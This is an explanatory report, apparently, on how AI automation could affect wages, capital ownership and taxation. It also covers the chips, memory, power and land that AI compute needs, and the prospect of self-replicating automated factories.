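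The evidence so far shows that people value human involvement in some goods and services, but not how they would divide a much larger income between human services and machine-made goods. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Imas also points to Starbucks, which hired more baristas per store after its management decided that automating its cafés had been a mistake.

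That division would determine the labour share, because if machines made everything else, wages could come only from spending on human services. If people spent 30% of their consumption on these services and the economy invested half of its output in machines, the labour share would be 15%. If the economy had also grown tenfold, total wages would be two and a half times what they are now, assuming a current labour share of 60%. Imas claims only that the relational sector will grow and keep the labour share from falling to zero, not that the share will hold steady.

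Trammell expects the share of spending that goes to human services to stay small. In the interview, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. The economist might have expected people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could likewise keep producing goods that nobody has thought of yet. Trammell allows that the share could grow instead, and Imas says economists lack the demand data to settle the question.

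Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines did the work sufficiently better. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never got tired and was always available. Some people would, but his argument seems strong for medical treatment. Few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it. Jobs in the relational sector may therefore be safest where people value the human effort itself, as in sport or religious services.

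### Land, energy and legal protection

Even with unlimited machine labour, the economy would need land, energy and raw materials. If energy were scarce, machines would cost more to run, so employers could pay people more before machines became the cheaper option. But workers also need food, heating and housing, so their wages would buy less if machines competed with them for land and energy. Korinek and Suh found that fixed resources can hold back growth and make wages fall further.

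Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, according to an estimate cited in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Trammell and Patel, who wrote the paper, expect the share to stay low for a long time, though it would presumably approach 100% if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. For now, the owners of machines have more to gain than most landowners. A cheap house would be a particularly poor investment because it contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

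Laws can also keep human labour scarce. If only people may serve as judges or priests, machines can't compete with them, however cheap they are. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and found that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) classed legal and regulatory protection as a temporary barrier, along with trust and slow adoption, and named human connection, sport, religion and the oversight of AI as more lasting reasons to employ people. Licences would also become harder to defend as machines got cheaper, since everyone who used the protected service would be paying the difference in price.

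### Who would own the income

Labour's share of income could already be falling. Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, cites figures showing that wages make up a declining share of US national income and profits a growing one. Others dispute how much of the long-term change comes from new accounting rules. Imas mentions research finding that the share has hardly fallen when the accounting rules are held constant.

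Past automation is a poor guide to full automation because, as Trammell points out, nobody has yet fully automated the production of anything. If you count the wages paid throughout the supply chain, only about half of the income from making American computers and electronics goes to capital, because people still build the machines, run the mines and design the factories.

Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. While machines needed workers to run them, adding capital made each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, which raised wages and limited the growth of inequality. Under full automation, extra machines would not need extra workers, so capital could keep accumulating without this limit, and its share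 of income could approach 100%.

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

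The real figure could be higher because owners of shares would probably gain more than owners of houses. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. The fastest-growing companies may also stay private for longer, which keeps small investors out. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing machines that make their workers more productive.

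This argument depends on the rich continuing to want more capital. If everyone eventually had enough machine-made goods, the prices of those goods could fall faster than their quantity grew, and income would shift towards scarce human services. Trammell answers that the argument needs only a few people who always want more, perhaps to build things in space or to gain influence. They would save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth, and machines could supply almost everything they bought. Imas replies that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. Past tycoons spent much of their fortunes on things like libraries, and their heirs often spent the rest, although Trammell thinks long-lasting trusts or much longer lives could change that.

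Very unequal ownership would not necessarily make people with little capital poorer. If returns reached 30% a year, $10,000 in savings would grow to about $138,000 in ten years. But about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and large fortunes would grow at the same rate or faster.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share will go to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality, and someone could accept one without the other. He also lists other issues that people tend to mix together in this debate, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

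### When falling wages shrink the economy

*Robots Are Us*, by the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes how automation could make later generations poorer even as technology improves. The paper circulated in 2015, and a version appeared in a journal in October 2026. In its model, people either write code or provide services that machines can't, which the paper calls prayers. Machines and code together make all other goods. People work when young, save for old age, and spend everything before they die.

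When code starts to last longer, programmers earn more at first, young people save more, and the economy grows. But old code accumulates and reduces demand for new code, so programmers go back to providing services, and wages fall there too. Young people then have less to save, and because their savings are the only source of new machines, the stock of machines shrinks.

Imas describes a simulation in which young people have a saving propensity of 0.2 (they save roughly a fifth of what they earn) and the share of old code that stays useful rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The stock of machines ends up 65% smaller and wages 25% lower. With a saving propensity of 0.85, people are permanently better off.

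The result comes mainly from assuming that only young workers save. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff defends this assumption by arguing that there is little evidence that older generations in rich countries care much about the next one. But if the owners of capital also save and invest, falling wages need not shrink the stock of machines. In models where families plan as if they will live forever, a shortage of machines raises interest rates, which encourages saving until the shortage ends. Real economies seem closer to these models. Rich people save more than poor ones, and around half of the money people leave to their heirs is what they did not live long enough to spend, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite. Capital can therefore pass to the next generation even if its owners are selfish.

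The decline would also be slow and would follow a boom. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have decades to respond.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models jobs in which beginners gain experience. If machines are only just productive enough to replace beginners, fewer people become experienced workers and long-run output falls, but if the machines are much more productive, output and welfare rise. The shortfall in young people's employment could therefore do lasting damage even if AI never came close to full automation.

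### Governments that depend on wages

Most governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a government collects 30% of wages and 10% of capital income. With a labour share of 60%, it raises 22% of GDP. At the 45% labour share in the extreme 2030 scenario, it raises 19%, and at 10% it raises 12%. To raise 22% with a labour share of 10%, it would have to more than double its tax rate on capital income, to 21%. Agrawal and colleagues write that taxing labour income "simply cannot function" in the long run of Restrepo's model, where almost no income comes from work.

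A government could still collect more money in total, because 12% of an economy three times as large is 64% more than 22% of today's. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) explains that higher wages make public services more expensive, while automation makes them cheaper. At full automation, teaching and care could cost much less to provide, but far more people might need an income from the state.

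### Taxing or sharing capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, and especially on large inheritances. Such a tax would slow growth, because when growth comes from accumulating machines, discouraging saving reduces it directly. Investors can also move their money. If they earn 5% a year and invest all their earnings in a country with lower taxes, it takes about ten years for that country to have twice as much capital as the one they are leaving. If they earn 100%, it takes one year. A single country would therefore find it hard to tax capital heavily during a growth explosion, so Trammell and Patel want governments to coordinate, though they admit this would be difficult.

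Taxes on land and natural resources avoid both problems, because owners can't move land abroad or reduce its supply. But these taxes can't raise more than the owners earn from those assets, and natural resources earn only about 5% of total income. A flat tax on consumption, with the money shared equally, would not discourage saving in a simple economy that grows by accumulating capital. However, it would let ownership, and perhaps political power, become more and more concentrated.

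A government could also give people income or capital directly. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, while a negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as people earn more. Both could help as soon as the law took effect. But if most people had no other income, whoever controlled the government would control their livelihoods.

Shares in companies would give people property of their own. Imas suggests a public investment fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and thinks people should not be able to sell their stake because they could lose it through fraud or a bad decision. The fund's income would rise as wages fell. If it owned a fifth of all capital, it would earn 8% of national income at a labour share of 60% and 18% at a labour share of 10%. It would take years to build up, though, and if most of the profits went to a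 few private firms, a fund that held only publicly traded shares could miss them.

Governments could instead try to steer companies towards technologies that raise the wages of low earners. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that this can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly, but works less well as labour becomes less important. Korinek and Suh found that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but would mean giving up a growing share of output. Benzell and colleagues warn against blunt measures such as weakening intellectual property rights, and found that carefully targeted redistribution could prevent the decline in their model.

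Poor countries without AI companies would have little capital income to tax. In the interview, Patel and his guests suggested that these countries should buy shares in the world's companies as well as train their workers. If many firms profited from AI, as they did from electricity, a fund holding shares in a broad range of companies would capture some of the gains. If a few AI companies kept most of the profits, a country would need to own shares in those companies, which might not sell them to the public.

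## Chips, power and land: rebuilding infrastructure around compute

AI workers run on chips in data centres. When a firm replaces an employee with an AI worker, its spending moves from wages to chips, electricity and buildings. The speed of automation then depends partly on how quickly people can supply them.

### From payroll to data centre

In physical terms, an AI worker is a running session of a model. The chips hold the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and a record of the text the session has processed. They produce text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. When the session ends, the same chips can serve another. Ten times as much AI work therefore needs ten times as much chip time, unless the chips or the software improve.

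Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the company's annualised revenue at $65 billion, so computing took about 60% of its revenue. Part of the computing is for research and training new models, which brings in revenue only later. Much of the spending goes to chip makers. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips through 2027.

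Compute spending cannot grow at Anthropic's recent pace for long without a larger economy to pay for it. Anthropic's compute bill has been rising fourfold a year, and four more years of that would take it past $10 trillion, about a third of today's US GDP. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth among the possible limits on compute, although higher output from AI would also help finance more of it.

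### How many AI workers one gigawatt could run

One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the biggest AI data centres now use roughly that much. The number of AI workers a gigawatt could support depends on a chain of assumptions, shown in the table for Nvidia's GB300 chip.

| Step | Assumption | Result for a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Power that reaches the servers | 80%, with the rest going to cooling and losses (assumed) | 800 MW |
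| Power per chip, with its share of other processors and networking | 2 kW (assumed) | 400,000 chips |
| Sessions per chip, cheaper open-weight model | 57.5 (benchmark result) | 23 million agents |
| Sessions per chip, most capable models | 0.9 to 5.2 (derived from Epoch AI's estimates) | 0.4 to 2.1 million agents |
| Working time | 168 hours a week, against 40 for an employee | Hours of 97 million workers (cheaper model) or 1.5 to 9 million (most capable models) |

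The figure of 57.5 comes from a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA published it for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with each agent receiving 30 tokens a second. The same results give 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would mean 61 million per gigawatt, nearly three times the number in the table. Most of the difference comes from which equipment's power is counted. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the benchmark measures only the graphics chip and its memory, leaving out other processors, networking and cooling.

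The estimate for the most capable models is based on *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which calculates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 to 2027. The total is 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies about 33 million GB300s at 57.5 agents per chip. The same chips could run 30 to 170 million agents with frontier models, or 0.9 to 5.2 per chip.

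The choice of model changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 64, far more than any assumption about power. The main uncertainty in *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, was already how much computation human-level AI needs. If it needs a great deal, only a few copies can run at first and the world hardly changes, but if it needs little, hundreds of millions can start work almost at once. Adding 100 million copies, each as productive as an average worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

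Agent counts also depend on how fast each agent is supposed to work. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. Multiplying each count by its speed gives almost the same total, about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt, because only the definition of an agent changes. Tokens a second per megawatt would be a better measure of supply.

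Hours are also a poor measure of useful work. AI compute already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, AI would already be doing more than all the world's office workers, and national statistics show nothing like that. Many of the chips in use are older and serve far fewer agents (1.4 per chip for Nvidia's H200 on the same benchmark), or are training models. The rest may sit idle, repeat failed work, or produce drafts a person still has to check.

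### What an hour of machine work costs

The same example gives a rough hourly cost for an AI agent that competes with a worker. If the site costs $40 billion and its equipment lasts four years, capital costs $10 billion a year. The $40 billion is on the high side, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour adds $0.6 billion a year. If every chip is always busy, an agent running one of the most capable models costs between $0.60 and $3.40 an hour, and one running the cheaper model costs about five cents an hour.

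Customers pay much more than this. Li and Bye estimated that if a fifth of the compute shipped through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over all 33 million chips, that is three to six times the yearly cost in the example. But AI companies may not find enough buyers for that much work at today's prices. Their revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold a year. Prices may therefore fall towards cost, and the ceiling on wages would fall with them.

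Electricity is only about 6% of the cost in this example, so doubling its price would hardly matter to the owner, but a year without power would waste $10 billion of ageing equipment. This is why AI companies pay so much to be connected sooner and can outbid other users of electricity.

### The supply chain from chip factory to cooling water

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. It began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Existing factories can switch to a new design much faster, and a batch of advanced chips takes roughly three to four months to make. Factories can therefore produce more AI chips within a year by making fewer other chips, but beyond that, output is limited by factory space and by the supply of chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

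*Memory.* AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers build by stacking memory chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. Li and Bye treat HBM as the bottleneck in chip production, so they estimated the supply of AI chips from projected memory shipments. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Micron broke ground on a new plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected the first output in 2027.

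Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base. It was the main bottleneck in chip production in 2023 and 2024. TSMC then roughly doubled its packaging capacity each year, because a packaging line is simpler than a chip factory and takes about a year to add.

*Servers.* Assemblers put the chips into racks, 72 to a rack for the GB300, with cooling pipes and network cables. Assembly takes weeks once all the parts have arrived, so delays at this step usually come from an earlier one.

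A large site needs transformers to reduce the grid's high voltage to a usable level. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Companies that want to generate their own electricity need gas turbines, and three manufacturers dominate that market. One of them, GE Vernova, said in December 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029. Factory capacity limits supply, and manufacturers have been slow to expand it because earlier booms ended badly.

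Connecting to the grid is often the longest wait in building a data centre. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said that large new data centres in northern Virginia could wait up to seven years. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, because the line needs permission from every place it crosses. Some companies get around the queue. The first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, started up 122 days after work began because its owner used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers.

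The New Carlisle site covers about 1,200 acres (five square kilometres), which is smaller than many large farms and airports. Sites that size are much scarcer if they must also have a high-capacity power line nearby and a council that will grant planning permission.

*Cooling water.* Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing one gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would take about 36 million litres a day, about what 30,000 American homes use. Closed systems and large fans use much less water but more electricity. A shortage of water can therefore rule out a site in a dry region or force a change of design without limiting the industry as a whole.

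Memory supply limits how many chips factories can produce, and a shortage raises the price of every chip. Power supply limits how soon those chips can be used. When power is short, finished chips sit idle or go to companies that have a power connection, possibly in another country.

### Where the build-out stood in autumn 2026

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Google's chips is currently growing faster than the total. Broadcom, which helps to make them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the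 second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The capacity of AI chips to run agents has grown faster than their arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Their combined peak speed at simple arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of agent requests they could handle grew by a factor of 4.6. Agents reread long histories of their own work, so they depend on chip memory and the speed of data transfer between chips, which newer designs have improved most. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about half of the total arithmetic speed and 73% of the capacity for agents. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity.

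The 4.6 is a modelled figure, and on one large model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of what Epoch AI's index predicts. Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised modelled capacity per chip eightfold, but moving to the next generation, Vera Rubin, should raise it only about 2.2 times.

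Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown even faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with several companies holding it in turn. The largest site in autumn 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computing equipment used an estimated 946 MW in September.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with 170 MW for computing. That is more than 2 kW per H100-equivalent, against about 0.8 kW at Colossus 2, so Huawei's chips need about two and a half times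 as much power for the same work.

Huawei is held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not by power, which China has plenty of. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then, the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. The United States has the best chips but a slow grid, so the main constraint on a data centre depends on where it is.

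Chip supply might soon outrun either demand or power, though Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye thought the number of chips could instead leave the world with more agents than it has work for. A shortage now could be followed by a glut if firms reorganise more slowly than chip makers expand. Those paying for chips are taking more risk than before. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or use up savings to keep building.

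### How much electricity

The IEA's April 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. Its central projection for 2030 is about 945 TWh, just under 3%. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report for the Department of Energy estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projected a share of 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

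These are modest shares of world electricity for a technology that might transform the economy, but the growth is concentrated in a few places, and the projection may be too low. An increase of 530 TWh a year is an average of about 60 GW. Li and Bye's estimate implies 33 million chips, which would need about 80 GW if they all ran at once and each used 2.5 kW of site power, as in the one-gigawatt example. So the chips shipped in three years could need more power than the IEA expected all data centres to add in six. Some will replace older chips, but unless the projection is too low, many of the rest will have to wait for a connection.

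Faster scenarios need much more capital and power. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the United States would need extra capital worth about two years of GDP. If a tenth of that went into data centres at $40 billion a gigawatt, they would need around 150 GW, roughly a third of the country's average electricity use today. The American grid could not connect that much load in three and a half years at anything close to its recent pace. Some of the data centres could be built abroad or run on their own gas turbines, but there is a waiting list for turbines too. Limits on power supply are therefore a stronger reason to doubt the scenario than the model's elasticities are.

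### What it costs everyone else

A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of the ordinary memory in a phone, so when memory makers switch a production line to HBM, they lose much more ordinary memory than they gain in HBM. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on Nvidia's blog, expected supply to tighten and prices to rise in the near term.

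AI demand for memory chips is already raising costs for phone and computer buyers. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, the market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, with a further fall in 2027. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger part of their cost. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. For someone in a poor country whose only computer is a cheap phone, the first noticeable effect of the AI boom may be that phones are harder to afford.

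The evidence on how data centres affect electricity bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states in the eastern United States and Washington, DC, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available at peak demand. Supply can't expand much between auctions, so a modest rise in expected demand can multiply the price, which every customer pays. The auction for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, including many not yet built.

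More demand can also lower bills. Much of what a household pays covers poles, wires and substations, which cost the same however much electricity passes through them. A new customer who uses spare capacity pays part of that cost. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price increases. Many grids still had spare capacity in those years. Once a region has to build new power stations and lines, the effect on bills depends on whether the regulator makes the data centre pay for them in full, even if it closes early. Otherwise, the company could close the site after ten years and leave other customers with a forty-year debt.

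### The size of the build-out in GDP

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated on 9 November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He put the total at about 0.6% after including extra spending by shareholders made richer by the accompanying stock market boom. These figures look surprisingly small, given that he expects the build-out to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

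Imports explain most of the gap. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending, including investment, and then subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $40 billion on a data centre in Ohio, of which $28 billion pays for chips and equipment from Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. Investment rises by $40 billion, imports rise by $28 billion, and US GDP rises by $12 billion, mainly the wages of builders and electricians and the profits of American suppliers. The rest adds to GDP elsewhere. (An American chip designer's profits on a chip that TSMC makes also belong in US GDP, although they can be hard to trace in the statistics.)

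The 0.3% counts only the construction. The larger economic effect would come later, from what the data centres produce, but Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". If they stay that way, the boom could end as the railway and telecoms booms did, with useful infrastructure and ruined investors. Investment would then fall, but much of the fall would be in imports, which would limit the damage. Falling share prices would be more of a problem because they would directly reduce spending by American households.

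### Local opposition

Voters in nearly every place with a ballot measure on data centres on 3 November 2026 sided against them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Local opposition to data centres is fairly easy to understand. A data centre needs many workers during construction but few afterwards. Most of the benefits go to the owners and to AI users elsewhere, while the noise, power lines and gas turbine exhaust stay in the town. Tax revenue is the main local gain, and many states have given part of it away to attract the projects.

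Forty-one local votes cannot stop a national build-out, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and a developer refused in one can try another. But few counties have land beside a high-capacity power line, so each refusal removes a site that is hard to replace and may add a year or two to the search. Opposition also tends to grow with the number of projects. If AI began to put many people out of work, as in the faster scenarios, voters would have another reason to refuse data centres, and refusing them is one of the few ways a town can influence AI.

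### Fast software and slow construction

Software can make existing chips more productive in weeks. Artificial Analysis observed that engineers have improved the systems that serve DeepSeek V4 Pro almost daily since its release. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that changes to one software library alone made its GB200 chips up to five times as productive in four months on tasks that need quick replies, though this is a vendor's best case. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter for three years, or about 13-fold a year, according to research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart summarises. That decline comes from better models and software as well as better chips.

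Plants and power lines take three to eight years to build. Companies can therefore apply a discovery in AI research to every chip they have already installed long before anyone can build a new site in response. The effect is more sudden when the installed stock is larger.

Suppose AI does tasks that account for a tenth of the economy's spending, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the weak-link calculations. Over four months, better software makes each chip five times as productive, while the number of chips grows by 36% (its usual pace of 2.5-fold a year). The amount of AI work rises nearly sevenfold, and output jumps by about 9%. Then the software gains run out, and a power shortage limits growth in the number of chips to 30% a year. Output nearly levels off, growing by only 0.4% over the following year. Even if the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, output would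 grow by only 1%.

The plateau would end when AI took on more kinds of work. Infrastructure would matter most then, because each new kind of work needs its own chips. A chip shortage would raise the price of chip time, and with it the ceiling on wages, so workers would have some protection until the shortage ended.

The past few years may have been such a jump. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in mid-2026, argues that AI grew so fast after 2022 because its ingredients already existed. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. There was plenty of digital text for training, and most office work was already done on computers. By the essay's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. In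 the year to mid-2026, arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth from converting existing factories is mostly over, and more now has to come from new ones.

The plateau may not be flat, for two reasons. First, companies can replace the chips at a site without waiting for a new power line. On the agent benchmark, a megawatt of H200s serves 2,600 agents and a megawatt of GB300s serves 61,400, so an old site with new chips could do over twenty times as much work on the same connection. Part of that gap comes from better tuning, since Nvidia prepared the GB300's software and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Second, firms would still be learning to use the AI they already had, so some of the jump in capacity would raise output only gradually.

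### Chips that AI helps to design

Better chip designs ease several shortages at once, because they get more work out of the same factory space, memory and electricity. Vera Rubin has only about 3% more memory per chip than Blackwell Ultra. Elmeleegy says agents get up to 30 times as much work done per dollar on it, and NVIDIA claims a similar gain per megawatt at a speed of 160 tokens a second for each user. Epoch AI's model estimates a gain of 2.2 times per chip. The vendor's figures are for a high speed at which the older chips may serve very few users, so 2.2 is a safer guide to ordinary work, and it is still a large gain from almost the same amount of memory.

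AI already helps improve chips and data centres in small ways. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips. It had also found a way to schedule work that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

Shortening the design process would have a bigger effect. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to test and bring into mass production. If AI cut the design work to six months, the chip would arrive in 18 months instead of three years. The gain would be smaller in practice, because chip companies already work on several generations at once and Nvidia brings out a new one about every year. Design teams also need a trial batch from the factory to find their mistakes, and better designers wouldn't shorten the months it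 takes to make one.

The effect on growth could still be large. Davidson and colleagues calculate that each doubling of research effort on chips has yielded roughly five doublings of quality. Those gains came partly from factories learning to print smaller circuits, and better design alone could not repeat them. AI could help with manufacturing research too, but new processes require building new machines and the factories to house them.

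## Automated factories that build more factories

A new chip design is of little use until someone builds a factory to make it, and factories still need people to build and run them. If robots could do that work, and could also run the mines and power stations that supply the factories, they could make more robots without waiting for more people. Physical production would then have its own feedback loop. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth that could follow.

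### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect physical production to speed up later and more slowly than AI research, because physical tasks are more varied than computer tasks and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

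In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers in factories and on building sites would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AI would also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers moving into physical jobs could also double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output to 12 times today's level, which they round to about ten.

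That is probably too high. The best firms already employ many of the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, implies a much smaller gain from better management. Binder uses data showing that an American factory near the top of its industry makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. Ten times the output would also need many more machines, since Binder's figures imply that running today's factories every hour of the week would only roughly double their output.

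In the second stage, robots replace people throughout production. A network of factories would make all the parts for more factories and robots, rather than any single robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling would take about a year, although one of their appendices ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things to precise designs. Small things are quicker to copy than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that physical production might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals are weak evidence for this because they eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial economy has to start from rock, air and sunlight.

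### The input-output estimate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The row for steel, for example, shows how much steel goes into cars, machinery and buildings. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses for its tables every five years, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

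Binder used these tables to ask how fast the economy could grow if labour were free and companies reinvested everything they made. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output has three uses, which the following equation adds up:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is a list of how much each of 398 industries produces. Ax is what they use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital. Kx is all the capital they need, so gKx is the new capital required to grow at rate g. There is a highest possible g, and only one mix of industries can sustain it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find both.

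A hypothetical economy has only machine shops and steelworks, and 100 identical machines that can work in either. A machine in a shop builds two-thirds of a new machine a year, and each new machine needs 2 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes a year. With 75 machines in the shops and 25 in the steelworks, the economy makes 100 tonnes of steel and 50 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, so it starts the next year with 140. At that rate, it grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If 80 machines worked in the shops, they could build 53 machines, but the other 20 would make only enough steel for 40.

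If each machine needs a human operator and the workforce is fixed, the 40 extra machines stand idle. If a robot operates each machine instead, and takes a fifth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine does, the economy can build about 42 machines with their robots each year. Building the robots lowers growth from 40% to 32%, but the number of people no longer limits it.

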